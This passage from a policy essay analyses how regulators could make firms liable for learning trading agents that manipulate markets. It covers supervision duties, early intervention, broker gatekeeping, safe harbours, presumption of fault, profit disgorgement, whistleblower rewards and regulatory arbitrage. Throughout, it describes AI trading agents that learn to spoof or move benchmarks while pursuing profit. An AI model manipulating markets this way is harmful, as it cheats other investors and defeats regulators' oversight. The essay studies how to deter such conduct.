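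In futures markets, the CFTC can also use its Regulation 166.3, which requires registered firms to supervise their business diligently. The CFTC can prove a breach without proving any other offence. Scopino (2016), in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price*, discusses such claims as a response to improper automated trading. In May 2024 the CFTC used the regulation against JPMorgan's securities arm and imposed a $200 million penalty over the same kind of gap in surveillance. The regulation doesn't cover trading firms that need not register, and it doesn't specify which tests a learning agent requires.

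### Acting earlier, with smaller penalties

Michael Barr, Rauterberg, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman studied agents that learned to move a benchmark. They propose legal reforms that would make liability more like supervision. The law would define manipulation by conduct rather than intent. Authorities would intervene earlier, with lower penalties and a lower burden of proof, and brokers would act as gatekeepers.

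Early action greatly reduces the penalty needed for deterrence. If the agent in the example earns its $10 million evenly over 250 trading days, it makes $40,000 a day. A supervisor who could stop it after ten days would limit the gain to $400,000. If the lower burden of proof also let the supervisor act in half of all cases, a penalty above $800,000 would be enough. A mistaken penalty of that size would also harm an honest firm much less than one of $100 million.

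But mistakes would be more common. An honest market maker might have to withdraw an agent several times a year because its cancellations looked suspicious. The first response should therefore usually be an order to explain or correct the agent, with a penalty if the conduct continues, since a firm that has been warned can hardly claim that it didn't know.

Brokers make useful gatekeepers because they see a client's orders before the exchange does and can cut off the client's access. Many are also much larger than their clients, so if they shared liability for a client's manipulation, the client's inability to pay would matter less. Brokers might respond by monitoring their clients better or by dropping small firms that use learning agents. A duty to carry out specified checks would give brokers less reason to drop those firms than full liability for whatever a client's agent does.

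Rauterberg sees these ideas as part of a shift in securities law from punishing individuals towards setting rules in advance. In December 2023, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would have put part of this into law. It would have made anyone who deploys an AI system liable for its violations of securities law, without proof of intent, unless they "took reasonable steps" to prevent them. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Such a law bases liability on the result but lets a firm defend itself by pointing to its process, so a design duty could define "reasonable steps", which the bill did not.

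### Combining the two

Shavell (1984) found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using regulation and liability together is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulators know too little about each firm's risks to set perfect rules, and liability is too weak when firms may avoid being sued or be unable to pay. For trading agents, the question is how a firm's testing should affect its liability.

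Under a safe harbour, a firm whose agent passed the required tests would face no penalty if the agent later manipulated the market. The best argument for a safe harbour is that it reduces legal uncertainty. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that when courts make mistakes, the risk of litigation discourages useful activity, and that regulation can reduce this risk. A market maker that can't predict how a court will view its cancelled orders may quote too cautiously.

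*Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation* explores a similar "compliance by design" defence for AI systems that trade on inside information. The defence would extend a provision that already protects firms with adequate internal barriers. It suits insider trading better than manipulation, because a firm can show that its agent never received a secret document but can't stop the agent from learning to spoof just by withholding one piece of information. A safe harbour for manipulation would also be most valuable to firms that knew where the tests were weak.

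A presumption of fault is less generous to firms. It would extend the rule already suggested for missing design comparisons, so a firm that skipped any required test would have to prove it was not at fault for manipulation that followed. If the firm did the tests properly, the regulator would have to prove fault as usual.

A third option is to make every firm return its profits from manipulation, even if it was not at fault. This is easier to justify than a strict fine, because a careful firm loses only what it should not have earned. But it deters very little by itself, since a firm caught one time in ten would still keep an average of $9 million of every $10 million it made. The table shows how these rules would treat three firms.

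| Rule | Tested properly, but the agent manipulates | Skipped tests, and the agent manipulates | Skipped tests, but the agent trades honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | Full penalty | Full penalty | Nothing |
| Process mandate alone | Nothing | Fine for skipping tests | Fine for skipping tests |
| Strict liability with a safe harbour | Nothing | Full penalty | Nothing |
| Presumption of fault alone | Nothing, unless the regulator proves fault | Full penalty, unless the firm disproves fault | Nothing |
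| Process mandate, presumption of fault and return of profits | Returns profits | Returns profits and pays the fine, plus a full penalty unless it disproves fault | Fine for skipping tests |

The combination in the last row seems best. It punishes skipped tests before anyone is hurt. A firm that tests properly must still give up any proceeds of manipulation, but it risks a larger penalty only if the regulator proves fault. Investigators would still have to separate those proceeds from lawful profit.

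This combination leaves firms with one bad incentive, which is to hide manipulation they discover. Suppose a firm finds that its agent has made $10 million by manipulation. Reporting it means losing the $10 million, while staying silent carries a one-in-ten chance of losing all $40 million, an expected cost of $4 million. Promising leniency on the fine won't persuade the firm to report, because repaying the profits alone costs more than the expected cost of silence.

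Rewards for informants could help, since the engineers who read the training logs are the people most likely to know about misconduct. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in larger cases. *AI-driven Market Manipulation and Limits of the EU law enforcement regime* (Azzutti, 2022) proposes that private "bounty-hunters" help to enforce the law in Europe. If the prospect of a reward raised the chance of exposure to one in two, silence would cost the firm $20 million on average, and it would do better to report.

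### Small firms and firms that move

A $1 million testing programme costs 0.2% of revenue for a firm with $500 million in revenue, but 10% for a firm with $10 million. Exempting small firms would ease this burden, but they are also the firms that fines deter least, because they have little capital to lose.

A regulator could instead let a small firm accept tighter order limits, enforced by its broker, in place of the full tests. If the limits kept the possible gain from manipulation below $500,000, a $5 million penalty would deter it even if it were detected only one time in ten. The firm could apply for higher limits once it could afford the tests. Such limits would do less to prevent collusion, because each agent's orders may be small.

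Firms may also move to where the rules are weakest. Fletcher and Le expect gaps in AI regulation to encourage this, and Azzutti warns that firms may choose between EU countries based on how strictly each enforces market abuse law. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* proposes giving ESMA more of the supervisory power that national authorities now hold.

A duty attached to market access would be harder to avoid than one attached to a firm's home country. If Nasdaq required a valid test for every learning agent, a firm in Singapore would need one to trade there. The firm could still use its agent in a different market. EU market abuse law doesn't cover spot foreign exchange, for example, so a strict duty for shares might lead some firms to use their learning agents to trade currencies instead.

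A firm that trades in New York, London and Frankfurt should not have to pay for three versions of the same test. Authorities could accept one another's results, but firms would then look for the most lenient tester. Each authority should therefore keep the right to rerun any test with its own scenarios, and should stop accepting results from a tester whose approved agents repeatedly fail.
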